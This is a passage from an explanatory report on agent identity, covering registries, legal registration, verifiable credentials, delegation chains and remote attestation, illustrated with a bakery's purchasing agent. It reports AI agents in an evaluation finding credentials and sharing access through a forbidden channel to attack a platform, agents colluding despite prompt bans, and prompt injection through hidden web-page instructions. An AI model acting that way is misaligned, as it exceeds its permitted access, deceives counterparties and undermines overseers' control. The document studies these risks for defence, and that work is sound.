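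The ratings are even less reliable. The registry's only safeguard against false praise is to bar an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating the agent, and an owner can get around this by opening another account. The registry also accepts ratings below 0 or above 100. Xiong and colleagues show that one further rating of (n + 1)τ − nm moves the mean of n ratings from m to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so a single rating of about −77,395 would cut its average to 50. The median cost of building or ruining a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains.

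The researchers flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as parts of coordinated Sybil groups. Without those reviewers' ratings, 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of rated agents on the three chains, respectively, would have no valid rating left. The researchers based the flags on patterns of activity, so some may be wrong. The specification warns against averaging everyone's ratings and expects users to choose reviewers they trust, but the services that would rate the reviewers do not yet exist. In May, the Validation Registry was not running on any of the three chains.

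*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that an agent's identity should link its operator, service address, software version, control over money, permitted tasks and past behaviour. An ERC-8004 registration guarantees only a number and an account that owns it, and whoever fills in the registration file decides what else to include.

### Pseudonyms, chips and covenants

A proposal from a workshop of 25 people in August 2026 (Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026) starts instead with who is responsible for the agent. A third-party registry would record that person or company and issue the agent a pseudonymous identifier. The flour merchant could confirm that the identifier is genuine without learning the owner's name. For a larger order, the merchant could ask for parts of an "agent profile", such as what the agent is authorised to do and which model it uses. A neutral party could hold more sensitive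 data and release it through legal process if the agent caused harm.

The identifiers are "pairwise", which in existing login systems means that each service sees a different identifier for the same user. That would stop two merchants from combining their records to follow the bakery's purchases. It would also stop them from discovering that the same agent had cheated them both, unless the registry linked the identifiers. The workshop's design needs no new law or public body, but it is only a proposal. The proposal acknowledges that any such system must cope with agents that split, merge or exist for 20 milliseconds.

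*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes tying identities to hardware. Many computers and security keys contain a chip with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified and nobody can copy out. To enrol, an agent proves that it has access to such a chip, and the registry refuses any chip that already supports another identity. Creating a thousand identities would therefore require a thousand devices. Because identities are permanent, a bad record would also be permanent.

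The rule has gaps. An organisation may run its own registry under its own domain, and other registries can detect a reused chip only if it shares its records or somebody compares them. Agents in the cloud often have only a virtual chip, which whoever controls the server can create at will. The lowest tier accepts agents with no hardware protection, to avoid shutting out legitimate ones. Drake's design also does not require a human operator, so a cheated merchant may have a device number but nobody to sue. The design is an individual Internet-Draft that expires on 16 October 2026, and its author works for 1id.com, a company that appears in the draft as an identity issuer.

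*The Covenant* (Howlett, 2026) centres on rules of conduct. Joining is voluntary, and each member agent carries a signed badge, which participating services check against a public registry before accepting a connection. Rules pass down a hierarchy from governments to organisations, users and individual agents, and each level may tighten the rules it inherits but not relax them. If an authority revokes a badge, participating services end the agent's sessions and freeze its unsettled payments. Howlett calls this self-enforcing, because an agent without a valid badge loses access to the market. That is true only once most services check badges. Until then, an expelled agent loses little, and a service that turns away agents without badges loses customers. *The Covenant* is another individual Internet-Draft, dated 8 June 2026, and the IETF has not endorsed it.

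### What a signed pledge proves

Suppose the marketplace requires every agent to sign the sentence "I will deal honestly with sellers" before entering. The signature proves only that someone with access to the private key signed that exact sentence, and a log can show the date by which they had signed it. The signature doesn't show whether a language model was involved, because a ten-line script would produce the same one.

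It also has no information about the instance that will negotiate next week, which may run on a newer model and will have the pledge in its context only if the harness puts it there. In Howlett's scheme, whoever holds the key one level above the agent signs its badge, which makes it easier to see who has accepted the obligation.

A free signature also cannot separate honest operators from dishonest ones, since both can sign equally easily. Unlike Schelling's house buyer, an operator who signs the marketplace's pledge has so far put nothing at stake. The pledge becomes useful when something else depends on it. It records the rule's wording, so the operator cannot later claim to have agreed to a different rule, and it gives the marketplace agreed grounds for expulsion. If an authorised person signs for the firm, the pledge may also help show that a contract exists.

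The marketplace should ask for a specific promise, such as keeping dated copies of competing offers, so that it has records to request if a seller complains. The operator can put the same promise in the agent's prompt.

### Registration by law

Private gates bind only those who choose to enter them. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who co-wrote the pseudonym proposal, argues that governments should require agents to register. She reasons that markets depend on people being able to sue, and that suing someone requires a name and an address for the court papers. Companies have to file both, so a supplier with an unpaid bill doesn't need to track down the shareholders. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) considers an agent that spends months running a retail business, signing supply contracts and setting prices. If the agent failed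 to pay a supplier, the supplier might have no way to find out who it was acting for.

Registration would help however the law assigns responsibility. If the user or the developer is liable, the supplier can use the register to find out whom to sue. If the law one day allows agents to own property and be sued in their own name, the register records which assets belong to which agent. Hadfield accepts that a private registry could manage relations among its members, but third parties, such as a bakery customer whose address the purchasing agent leaks, need a public one because they never joined the marketplace.

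Hadfield would enforce the requirement by making counterparties check an agent's registration, much as employers must check that a new worker is allowed to work. Revocation would then act as an off-switch, because an agent without registration could no longer find anyone to trade with. How quickly this worked would depend on how often counterparties checked. For AI models, which she would also register, Hadfield suggests that buyers might have to check at every call. Revocation would stop an agent from trading, but its software would keep running and could still break into a database, since that doesn't require the owner's consent.

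*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a registration system meant to attract operators rather than compel them to join. Werbach treats registration as a constitutive act, which creates a legal object much as filing the right papers creates a company. Basic registration would only give the agent an identifier. Standard registration would create the legal object and bring legal protections. The incentive would be limited liability, which would prevent claimants from pursuing everything the owner has if the agent caused a loss. Courts could lift the limit when owners abused it, as they do with companies. Full registration would also require a surety bond, under which a third party guarantees payment, and a contract that sets out how disputes are resolved. Werbach expects the registration records to make agents insurable, which would attract more operators without a government mandate.

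The incentive is strong, but the people an agent harms would pay for it. If an agent causes a loss of $50,000 and its owner's liability stops at $10,000, the victims bear $40,000 unless a bond or an insurer covers the difference. In Werbach's scheme, the protections begin at the standard tier, but the bond is compulsory only at the full tier. How much victims lost would depend largely on where the law set the limit and whether insurance became common before such losses did. Government would also have to be involved, because a private registry can't limit what a third party may claim in court.

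Hadfield and colleagues report two related legislative proposals: a bill before Argentina's Congress that would give legal personhood to companies run by agents, and a July 2026 proposal in Delaware for an "Artificial Intelligence Company". They are not convinced that such entities are necessary, since existing law can hold people and companies responsible. They also note that an owner might use one to escape liability.

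### Estonia and China

Estonia has gone furthest in announcing a national scheme for agents. The Estonian Government's press release *Prime Minister Michal* (17 June 2026) reported that an advisory board had agreed to develop "AI ID codes" and that the prime minister supported the plan. The codes would let an agent act for a person, company or organisation within defined limits, and let others verify and audit what it did. According to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*, an agent might, for example, be limited to viewing data, preparing a document or acting up to a certain sum.

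This is so far only a decision to build a register. A later headline summary from ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent's leash in the receiving system* mentions a "draft register of AI agent codes", which suggests progress but doesn't show that any agent has a code. Estonia has an advantage over most countries because its citizens already use a state-backed electronic identity, which an agent's code could refer to. The scheme resembles a power of attorney more than a promise of good conduct. The flour merchant could use it to check whether the bakery's agent may spend $240, but not whether the agent is telling the truth about a competing offer.

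China already has registration regimes for algorithms and chatbots, as Hadfield notes, while the United States has none specifically for AI. Registering a chatbot makes the product known to the state but doesn't identify the user behind any one of the thousands of instances that may be running. A merchant dealing with an agent needs to know who that user is.

### Coming back under another name

The strongest objection to registration is that an expelled operator can register again. The designs differ a good deal in how hard they make this.

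| Design | What an expelled operator needs to return | Who stands behind the agent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | Another host name, possibly a free subdomain | Whoever controls the domain; company details optional | Draft specification with working software |
| ERC-8004 | Another account and a small fee | Nobody the registry identifies | Draft standard, in use since January 2026 |
| Pseudonymous identifiers | Another person or company to register under | A person or company known to the registry | Workshop proposal |
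| Hardware registry | Another device, or none at the lowest tier | Nobody in particular | Individual Internet-Draft |
| The Covenant | A badge from another participating organisation | The organisation or user above the agent | Individual Internet-Draft |

Linking agents to legal persons is the best of these defences because people cannot replace themselves, though they can get around it by setting up shell companies. ANS offers a weaker version in which a rating service can group all agents that share a Legal Entity Identifier, but this works only for operators who chose to provide one. How much easy re-entry weakens a penalty depends on what the operator stands to lose through deposits and liability.

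A person who runs many agents is not necessarily committing fraud. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 each. Some of those people may have had good reasons. Running many agents becomes a problem when a service counts each one as a separate voice. Reid and colleagues also point out that an attacker can take over other people's agents and use them to sway a group. A stricter gate would not have kept those agents out, because each would have a genuine registration and a real owner.

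*AgentValve* therefore tries to limit the damage from false identities rather than prevent their creation. Each agent decides how much it will risk on the agents it deals with. A cluster of fakes can never receive more credit than honest agents have extended to it, however many members it adds. But an honest newcomer also starts with very little credit.

Some agents will never register. Hadfield would require counterparties to check for registration, and Howlett would exclude agents without badges from the market. Both approaches work better for businesses that sell to other businesses than for those that sell to the public, because an agent can use its owner's account and pass for a human customer. To prevent this, a shop would have to ask its human customers to prove that they are human, a burden that Hadfield and colleagues count among the drawbacks of agent IDs. They also warn that strict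 controls on ordinary payments could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, where nobody checks identity and payments cannot be reversed. A gate with modest entry requirements might therefore cover more agents than a demanding one.

Registration also takes away people's anonymity. A competitor could learn from a public log of agents and their versions when a company launched a new purchasing system. Drake keeps identity records separate from records of behaviour so that registries do not become tools of surveillance, but any two services that see the same permanent identifier can still match their records. Pseudonyms deal with this better, but they create one registry that holds everyone's identity and will attract both thieves and governments. The Estonian authorities have a different concern. They want to prevent situations in which people must give an AI assistant access to all their data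 and rights to use it (Euronews, 2026).

Whoever writes the rules for a gate gains power over everyone who needs to pass through it. In Howlett's hierarchy, a government could halt every registered agent in its territory, and the draft leaves open who may hold authority at the top. The technical designs concentrate power less visibly. Drake's governing body would decide which manufacturers' chips count as proof of identity. In ANS, one company may run both the registration authority and the log meant to guard against its misconduct, and Courtney and colleagues concede that it could then forge entries. They propose publishing the log's combined hash on an independent ledger and allowing several competing authorities. Competition protects operators from an unfair registrar, but it also lets an expelled operator apply elsewhere unless the registries share their lists of expulsions. If they do,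 a mistaken expulsion can bar the operator from all of them, which makes the right to appeal much more important.

The burden on small developers depends on what the gate requires. A fee of $10 per agent is trivial for a firm with one purchasing agent but comes to $1 million for someone creating 100,000 false identities. An audit costs a small firm nearly as much as a large one and does little to deter a well-funded fraudster. ANS requires a new registration for every software change, though its designers provide a tool that reduces the process to one command. Hardware requirements burden honest firms too, since a company with 500 agents would need 500 devices to give each its own hardware-backed identity. A sensible gate would probably charge a small fee per identity and reserve expensive vetting for agents that handle large sums or sensitive data. A small firm's purchasing agent could then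 register for a few dollars and place small orders until sellers had reason to trust it.

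## Credentials: what they prove and how they are checked

A seller can gather its own evidence about a buyer by starting with small orders and seeing whether each is paid, or it can save time by accepting evidence from someone who already has it. A credential is a signed statement about an agent. The issuer writes and signs it, the holder (here the agent's software) keeps and presents it, and the verifier (the counterparty) checks it. The verifier doesn't need to contact the issuer, just as a bar can check a driving licence without telephoning the licensing office, but it must already have decided which issuers to trust.

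### One credential from issue to revocation

The verifiable credential is a standard format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. In *AI Identity*, a survey of about 80 sources, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) describe it as part of the foundation for credentials that an agent can take from one organisation to another.

Suppose the marketplace issues such a credential to the bakery's purchasing agent. The agent's software creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one to the marketplace. The marketplace replies with a random number, which the software signs to show that it has the private key. A clerk at the marketplace then looks up the bakery in the company register and asks its owner to confirm that this agent may buy for her. Cryptography doesn't help with that step, so if the clerk telephones an impostor, the marketplace will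 issue a cryptographically valid credential that contains a false statement.

The credential is a short file containing identifiers for the marketplace and the agent, the claim ("may place orders of up to $200 for the bakery"), start and end dates, and an address where the marketplace lists credentials it has withdrawn. The marketplace signs the whole file, so changing $200 to $2,000 would make the signature invalid.

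The identifiers can be decentralised identifiers (DIDs), another W3C standard. A DID is a string that software uses to look up its owner's public keys. One common kind uses web domains. For example, did:web:market.example points to a file on market.example. The owner of this kind of DID can replace a stolen key without changing the identifier. Anyone can create a DID without asking a central identity provider, so having one doesn't show that its owner is trustworthy.

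When the agent orders $180 of flour, it sends the merchant its credential. The merchant's software replies with a fresh random number, and the agent's software signs that number together with the merchant's address. Someone who recorded the exchange could not reuse it, because the merchant's software will choose a different number next time. The merchant's software then checks both signatures, the dates, the list of withdrawn credentials and whether the merchant accepts this issuer. It must also compare the claim with the order, or it would accept a genuine $200 credential for a $900 order.

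The merchant now knows the agent's limit, which weakens the bakery's bargaining position, because a seller who knows that a buyer can spend $200 has less reason to quote $170. Zero-knowledge proofs can avoid this problem by letting the holder prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The agent could prove that its limit is at least $180 without revealing the limit.

A credential expires automatically, but the marketplace needs to revoke it if it should end sooner. If this one runs until 31 December and the owner dismisses the software firm on 3 March, it would otherwise stay valid for another 303 days. In one W3C method, the issuer gives each credential a position in a long list of zeros and ones, and revokes it by changing its zero to a one. A merchant checking a credential downloads the whole list, which has at least 131,072 positions, so the marketplace can't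 tell from the download which agent the merchant is checking. Merchants often save the list to avoid downloading it repeatedly, so one that keeps its copy for a day may accept a revoked credential for up to a day.

Issuers can avoid most of this delay by making credentials last only an hour. A thief then has at most an hour to use a stolen one. But the agent needs 24 credentials a day, and it can't trade if the marketplace's server goes down.

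Neither method cancels an order the merchant has already accepted. Revocation also depends on somebody remembering that the credential exists. The Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organisation, warns about unused credentials that attackers can exploit and identities left behind after an operator retires an agent, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*.

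### Three ways to deceive a verifier

Chan and colleagues set four conditions for relying on an agent's ID and derive a threat from each of the first three. The conditions also apply to credentials.

| Condition | Threat | What an attacker might do | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ID arrives as its author wrote it | Tampering | Raise the bakery's limit to $2,000 on the way to the merchant | Encrypted connection |
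| The claimed author wrote it | ID spoofing | Write a new ID and attribute it to the marketplace | Digital signature |
| It belongs to this instance | Instance spoofing | Attach the purchasing agent's real ID to his own agent | Cryptographic link between the ID and the instance's messages |
| The verifier trusts the author | None derived | – | Reasons from outside the ID system |

Web security has dealt with tampering and forged signatures for decades. Instance spoofing is harder to prevent, because an AI agent is software that its operator can copy. The merchant's random number stops a thief who has only the credential, but not one who also has the private key. If the software firm gives every instance the same key, the merchant can't tell the bakery's instance from one working for a café across town, or from one that an attacker has hijacked with text on a web page.

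SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, gives each instance its own key. Before a program gets a short-lived certificate, a service on the same machine checks properties such as the account the program runs under and the software package it came from. Another program on that machine therefore can't get the same certificate just by asking for it. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block already uses SPIFFE with related standards for its agents. SPIFFE still doesn't detect hijacking, because hijacking leaves the program and its key unchanged. More generally, Otsuka and colleagues write that current mechanisms authenticate the "container" of an identity but not its content, meaning the model's weights, the system prompt and the purpose of the next action.

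An ID that meets all four conditions can still be inaccurate, and its owner can still misuse it by lending it or by using it to buy something for an agent without one, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor. If an attacker uses the bakery's ID to order two tonnes of rye, the owner may have to prove that she didn't place the order. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

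### Borrowed passwords and shared keys

These refinements do not yet matter to most organisations. Otsuka and colleagues cite industry figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are long passwords that programs send to online services, and the rest let them use human credentials.

On 27 August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) criticised the practices of giving agents people's passwords and giving them API keys. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that when people give agents their own passwords, nobody can establish afterwards who acted. If the purchasing agent logs in as the bakery's owner, the merchant's records will show her name whether she or the agent placed the order. API keys don't identify anyone, because any person or program with a copy can use them, and developers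 often leave copies in configuration files and logs.

If a credential works for whoever presents it, any number of agents can use it. OpenAI's agents exploited this kind of weakness in July 2026, when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Biometric Update reports that the agents found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with each other through a channel they were not supposed to have. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack.

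NIST recommends tokens (temporary electronic passes) that expire quickly, work with only one service and require a signature made with the holder's private key. An agent that found such a token in a log could not use it without the key.

### How authority passes down a chain

The bakery's owner can delegate to the purchasing agent, giving it limited authority of its own, instead of lending it her password. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens, already handles simple delegation. In an extension for agents, the token has separate fields for the person and the agent acting on her behalf. A payment service can then record that the agent placed the order for the owner.

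Delegation gets more complicated when agents create sub-agents. The purchasing agent might start one to compare prices at 40 mills. That sub-agent needs to read price lists but not to pay for anything. Under a rule engineers call scope attenuation, an agent may pass on all or part of its authority, but never more than it has. The owner's original permission therefore limits what every agent below her can do, even if an attacker takes one over.

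Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, turns this principle into a test that software can run. Every certificate includes four constraints, which the verifier compares with those one level above. With made-up figures, the bakery's chain might have these constraints:

| | Owner | Purchasing agent | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive access | Bank details | Placing orders | Reading price lists |
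| Further levels of delegation | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Permitted models | A, B, C | A, B | B |
| Requests per minute | 60 | 30 | 30 |

A sub-agent may have no more access, no more models and no higher a request rate than its parent. The number of further levels of delegation allowed must fall at every step, which prevents an endless chain. If an attacker took over the purchasing agent and made it sign a certificate giving the sub-agent access to the bank details, the signature would be valid, but the certificate would fail the comparison with the purchasing agent's own permissions. Agents in this scheme may delegate to other agents, but they cannot vouch for people or companies.

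The test compares each sub-agent only with its parent, so ten sub-agents could each have the parent's full rate of 30 requests a minute, or 300 altogether. Likewise, an agent that passes its $200 spending limit to ten sub-agents has authorised up to $2,000 of purchases, even though no sub-agent has a higher limit than its parent. An owner who wants to cap the total needs a single counter that all the agents share, for example at the payment service.

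An agent's authority is harder to check when the chain of delegation crosses several organisations. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace an agent's authority back to the person who gave it. The services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions. If one organisation's system has a permission called "purchase" and another's has "orders.write", a program can't work out which is narrower. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as one attempt to pass the details of an authorisation along such a chain.

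A record of the chain also helps after something has gone wrong. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that creates sub-agents with several AI providers and directs them all to make scam calls. If each sub-agent's ID links to its parent's, the police can follow the links from one call to the person behind the campaign. Without these links, they might have to trace the calls through internet providers, so the main benefit is speed. A careful scammer would use providers that don't issue IDs, unless telephone companies refused to connect agents without IDs.

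Narrow authority limits the damage an agent can do, but it doesn't stop misuse within the limits. Suppose a dishonest mill hides an instruction on its web page, and a bakery's purchasing agent reads it and orders $180 of flour the bakery doesn't need. The agent's credential and every certificate in the chain are valid, and the order is below the spending limit. Security engineers call this a confused-deputy attack, because the attacker has no authority of their own and uses the agent's.

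### Binding a certificate to a list of tools

A credential describes an agent as it was on the day of issue. Kantara uses the term "identity drift" for agents whose capabilities change while their authorisation stays the same. Zhou addresses this with a capability-bound certificate, which becomes unusable when the agent's tools change. Zhou works for Genupixel Technology, which built the system and produced the performance measurements.

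Zhou includes an agent's tools in the certificate and leaves out the conversation, because the tools determine which actions are possible and rarely change, while the conversation influences which of those actions the agent chooses and changes with every message. The design relies on this distinction, which the software around a language model can maintain even though the model receives both as one stream of text.

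For each tool *i*, the issuer records a name, a version, a hash *hᵢ* and the permissions *Pᵢ*. If the tool's source code is public, *hᵢ* is the hash of that code. The issuer puts the entries into a fixed order and format, so that the same tools always produce the same result, and hashes the whole list with a widely used formula called SHA-256:

H(certificate) = SHA-256(name₁, version₁, h₁, P₁; …; nameₙ, versionₙ, hₙ, Pₙ)

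The issuer signs a certificate that contains a hash of the agent's tools. When the agent requests access, the verifier computes the hash again from the agent's current tools and grants access only if the two hashes match.

Suppose the issuer certifies the purchasing agent with three tools, which search catalogues, place orders and ask the owner for approval. The certificate contains the list's hash, which begins with 8d41. An employee of the software firm then adds a web browser so that the agent can compare more prices, and the hash of the new list begins with c07e. An ordinary certificate would still be valid, because the agent's name and key haven't changed. With this certificate, the verifier computes the new hash, finds that it doesn't match the certified one and refuses access to the payment service.

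The refusal is sensible even if the employee meant well, because a browser exposes the agent to instructions that strangers have planted on web pages and lets it send customers' addresses to any site. A person now has to decide whether an agent with a browser should be able to spend the bakery's money. If they approve, the issuer signs a new certificate.

The full check has four phases, and a failure in any of them ends it:

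1. The verifier confirms that the chain of certificates starts with an issuer it accepts, that every signature is valid and that no step widens the constraints.
2. It recomputes the hash of the tool list and compares it with the certificate.
3. It confirms that the requested access is no more sensitive than the certificate allows.
4. It checks whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.

The basic version of verification takes 97 microseconds, so a computer could complete about 10,000 checks a second in sequence. An enhanced version takes 13.8 milliseconds, roughly 140 times as long, but lets an agent prove facts about its certificate without revealing the full list of tools, which might interest a competitor. In Zhou's trials with chains of 5 to 20 agents and real model calls, the whole system added less than 0.02% overhead. Even if independent tests found ten times that overhead, the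 delay would be too small to justify skipping the check.

The second phase has a more serious weakness, because the verifier needs a truthful list of the agent's current tools. Within one company, the program that connects the agent to its tools can supply this list. But the flour merchant would have to get it from the software firm, and a dishonest firm could send the old list with three entries. Zhou's framework adds other checks on what an agent ran, such as hardware reports or repeating its computation, but the tool hash alone gives an outsider little protection against the operator.

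Tools with private source code are another gap, because the issuer can hash only their public description (the name, version and interface). If the company behind a price-comparison service starts favouring mills that pay it, the description and the hash stay the same. The tool list also reveals little about what an agent can do if it can write and run its own programs. Such an agent can fetch a web page, for example, without having a browser on its list.

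Routine maintenance also invalidates certificates. If the purchasing agent had twelve tools and each had one update a month, the firm would need up to 144 new certificates a year. NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. An issuer could sign small updates automatically, but it would then also sign any malicious code an attacker slipped into one.

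As published, Zhou's fourth phase checks for revocation by looking up only the certificate of the agent requesting access. Unless it also looks up the certificates above that one in the chain, revoking the purchasing agent's certificate would leave its sub-agents' certificates working until they expired.

### Putting a constitution in the credential

The tool hash doesn't cover the declared principles. The software firm could delete all three of its rules from the system prompt, and the purchasing agent's certificate would still be valid because its tools hadn't changed. An obvious remedy is to add a hash of the constitution or system prompt to the credential. Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar framework for models, which puts a hash of the model's parameters and software version in its DID file so that changing the model invalidates the identity.

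If the credential contained a hash of the firm's rules, the flour merchant could download the published rules, compute their hash and compare the two. A match would show that these are the exact rules the issuer signed for, so the firm could not show strict rules to sellers and lenient ones to the bakery under the same credential.

A matching hash wouldn't show that the agent was running on the text, let alone following it. The Cournot firms mostly colluded even though their prompts contained the ban. The check also doesn't evaluate what the text says, so a constitution that reads "deceive sellers whenever it pays" has a hash as valid as any other.

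The software firm may want to keep its instructions secret and publish only their hash, but the merchant may still be able to work them out. If the merchant knows the standard wording and lacks only the spending limit, it can hash the text with every whole-dollar limit from $1 to $1,000 and see which one matches, all in a fraction of a second. The firm can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing and keeping that string secret, but then the merchant can't check the instructions against the hash until the firm reveals both the text and the string.

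The firm might instead publish the rules that concern sellers and keep the rest private, with a separate hash for each part. Sellers could then read the promises made to them. But the private part might say "ignore the public rules when bargaining", and sellers couldn't tell from its hash. An independent reviewer would have to read both parts and vouch that they don't conflict.

### Standards in late 2026

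NIST has become a focus for work on agent identity through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. NIST's February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, consists largely of questions. These include whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke its credentials (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). NIST received more than 600 responses.

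Respondents disagreed about how much needs to be new. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, described one camp that wants to adapt existing standards and a smaller one that wants to replace them, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. SpruceID, which sells credential software, asked NIST to test OAuth delegation side by side with credentials that contain an agent's permissions. The company has an interest in the result, but a trial would be more useful than further argument.

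NIST's August post recommends building on OAuth, SPIFFE and similar standards. On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from theft and misuse. The centre also outlined a project that month to demonstrate agent identity in software development, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 27 October 2026), written for NIST, sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have its own identity, which others can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave records that it cannot alter. The principles also separate what an agent has permission to do from what it decides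 to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten, and it plans to publish a practice guide with working examples.

Otsuka and colleagues reached a similar view in April, when they judged how well individual standards and drafts suit agents:

| Standard | Purpose | Verdict | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE and WIMSE | Identify running programs | Available | Don't cover what a program may do |
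| OAuth 2.0 | Gives an application limited access | Partial | Handles only one step of delegation |
| SAML | Logs people in through a browser | Fails | Assumes a human at the browser |
| Model Context Protocol | Connects agents to tools | Partial | Leaves identity out of its scope |
| A2A | Lets agents find and contact each other | Partial | Signed descriptions, with gaps in consent and permissions |
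| AIMS | Combines existing standards for agents | Partial | Early draft with an unfinished security section |

The survey lists five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes. The first is semantic intent verification, which means checking that an action matches what the principal wanted. The second is accountability when agents delegate repeatedly. The third is the integrity of an agent's identity, which is hard to protect because an attacker can change a prompt or steal a key without touching the model. The fourth is opaque and poorly enforced governance. The fifth is what the survey calls operational sustainability. It cites a study of company systems that found 144 non-human identities for every human one, which suggests the scale of the work.

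Otsuka and colleagues argue that more engineering alone will not close these gaps. That seems right for intent, because an agent receives its credential before it acts and can still choose badly afterwards. The argument is less convincing for delegation. Zhou's certificates already enforce narrowing within one system. Organisations still lack a shared format and vocabulary, but standards bodies in other fields have often agreed on these, if slowly.

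Revocation may be a more immediate problem. A NIST workshop in May, with more than 400 participants, identified it as an area that needs more attention, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Participants noted that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that has access to several services. Revoking one credential may not stop it either. If the marketplace revokes the purchasing agent's credential, the agent may still have a token for the payment service and a password for a mill's own website. The bakery's owner can cancel those only if someone has kept a list of them.

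## Attestation: proving what software is running

The flour merchant can check every signature on the purchasing agent's credential and still depend on the software firm to report which model, prompt and tools the agent is using. A self-attestation doesn't solve this problem, because it is only another signed statement by the agent or its operator, such as a promise to deal honestly or a description of the agent's model. In a remote attestation, a chip signs a report of the software that a computer has loaded, which gives the merchant evidence that doesn't depend on the firm's word.

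*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft with an expiry date of 2 October 2026, proposes a detailed form of self-attestation built on a chain of signed records. The developer signs separate records of the training data, the finished weights and the deployment, and then signs every reply the model produces. Each record contains a hash of the one before it, and each reply carries the hash of the weights.

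The software that signs a reply never uses the model's weights, so a provider that has switched to a cheaper model could sign with the same key and attach the old model's hash. Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT* that a provider would have a motive to do this, because smaller models cost less to run. The signed record would still be useful in a dispute, since the provider couldn't deny having made the claim. Sharif's deployment record also has a field for a hardware report, which is the only part the provider can't simply write itself.

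Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, hash only the agent's mandate, its forbidden acts and the limits of its authority. The agent's software recomputes the hash each time it starts, and anyone else can recompute it too. The hash leaves out weights, memory and tools, because an identity based on them would change with the agent's first update. This solves the problem of routine updates seeming to void a declaration, but the hash alone doesn't help the merchant much, because somebody other than the firm still has to vouch for the program that computes it.

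### How a chip reports on its software

Remote attestation depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including its administrator. Intel and ARM build such environments into their processors, and NVIDIA's H100, a chip widely used for AI, has a similar mode. If the software firm ran the purchasing agent in a TEE, the merchant could check it in three steps:

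1. As the processor loads the agent's software into the protected area, it hashes the code and the starting data. The result is called a measurement. If the starting data includes the system prompt, changing one rule changes the measurement. A large model's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes, so the measured program may load them separately and refuse to run unless their hash matches one written in its own code.
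2. The merchant's software sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing that number, the measurement and the version of its own built-in software, using a key that the manufacturer has certified and that other programs on the machine can't read. The report can also include a public key created inside the protected area, which lets the merchant confirm that later messages come from the measured software.
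3. The merchant's software checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificate and the random number, and compares the measurement with an expected value.

Establishing the expected measurement takes the most work, because a measurement is a meaningless string until someone knows which program produces it. If the firm publishes its code, anyone can build the program and compute the measurement, as long as the build produces identical files each time. If the firm keeps its code private, an auditor has to read it and publish the measurement. Someone has to repeat this work after every update.

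Remote attestation adds little overhead to running a model and works for any model that fits on the supported hardware. Zhou describes its guarantee as the strongest available because it rests on a definite match rather than statistics, but notes that most services offering models over the internet don't provide it. In the purchasing agent example, if the software firm runs the harness on its own server and pays another company for access to the model, a report from the firm's processor covers only the harness. The merchant would need a second report from the model provider.

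The merchant also has to trust the chip maker. If a manufacturer certified a key outside a genuine chip, whoever had that key could sign false reports. A flaw in the processor's built-in software could also make false reports possible. In 2025, several groups of researchers published attacks that used physical access to the server to recover secrets the chip should have protected, in some cases including the keys that sign reports.

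Such attacks are most worrying when the operator keeps the server in its own building, because the operator is the party the merchant is trying to check. Tampering is harder if the operator rents a machine in a large data centre, but then the merchant must also trust the data centre's owner.

### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof of computation removes the need to trust a chip. The provider runs the model, records the intermediate numbers and uses them to produce a file that anyone can check without having the weights. In the notation Solberg (2026) uses in *Sable*, the file proves that y = F(W, x, r), meaning that a model F with committed weights W, given the prompt x and the random seed r, produces the reply y.

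Some calculations can be checked without repeating them. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a server returns C as the product of A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Computing the product in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random list r of 1,000 numbers and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes only three million multiplications. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ for almost every choice of r.

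Proof systems apply related methods to the whole model. They derive the random numbers from a hash of the prover's earlier commitments, so the prover can't choose convenient ones and other people can check the file later. Solberg puts the error probability of Sable's underlying proof at 2⁻¹⁰³, which is negligible.

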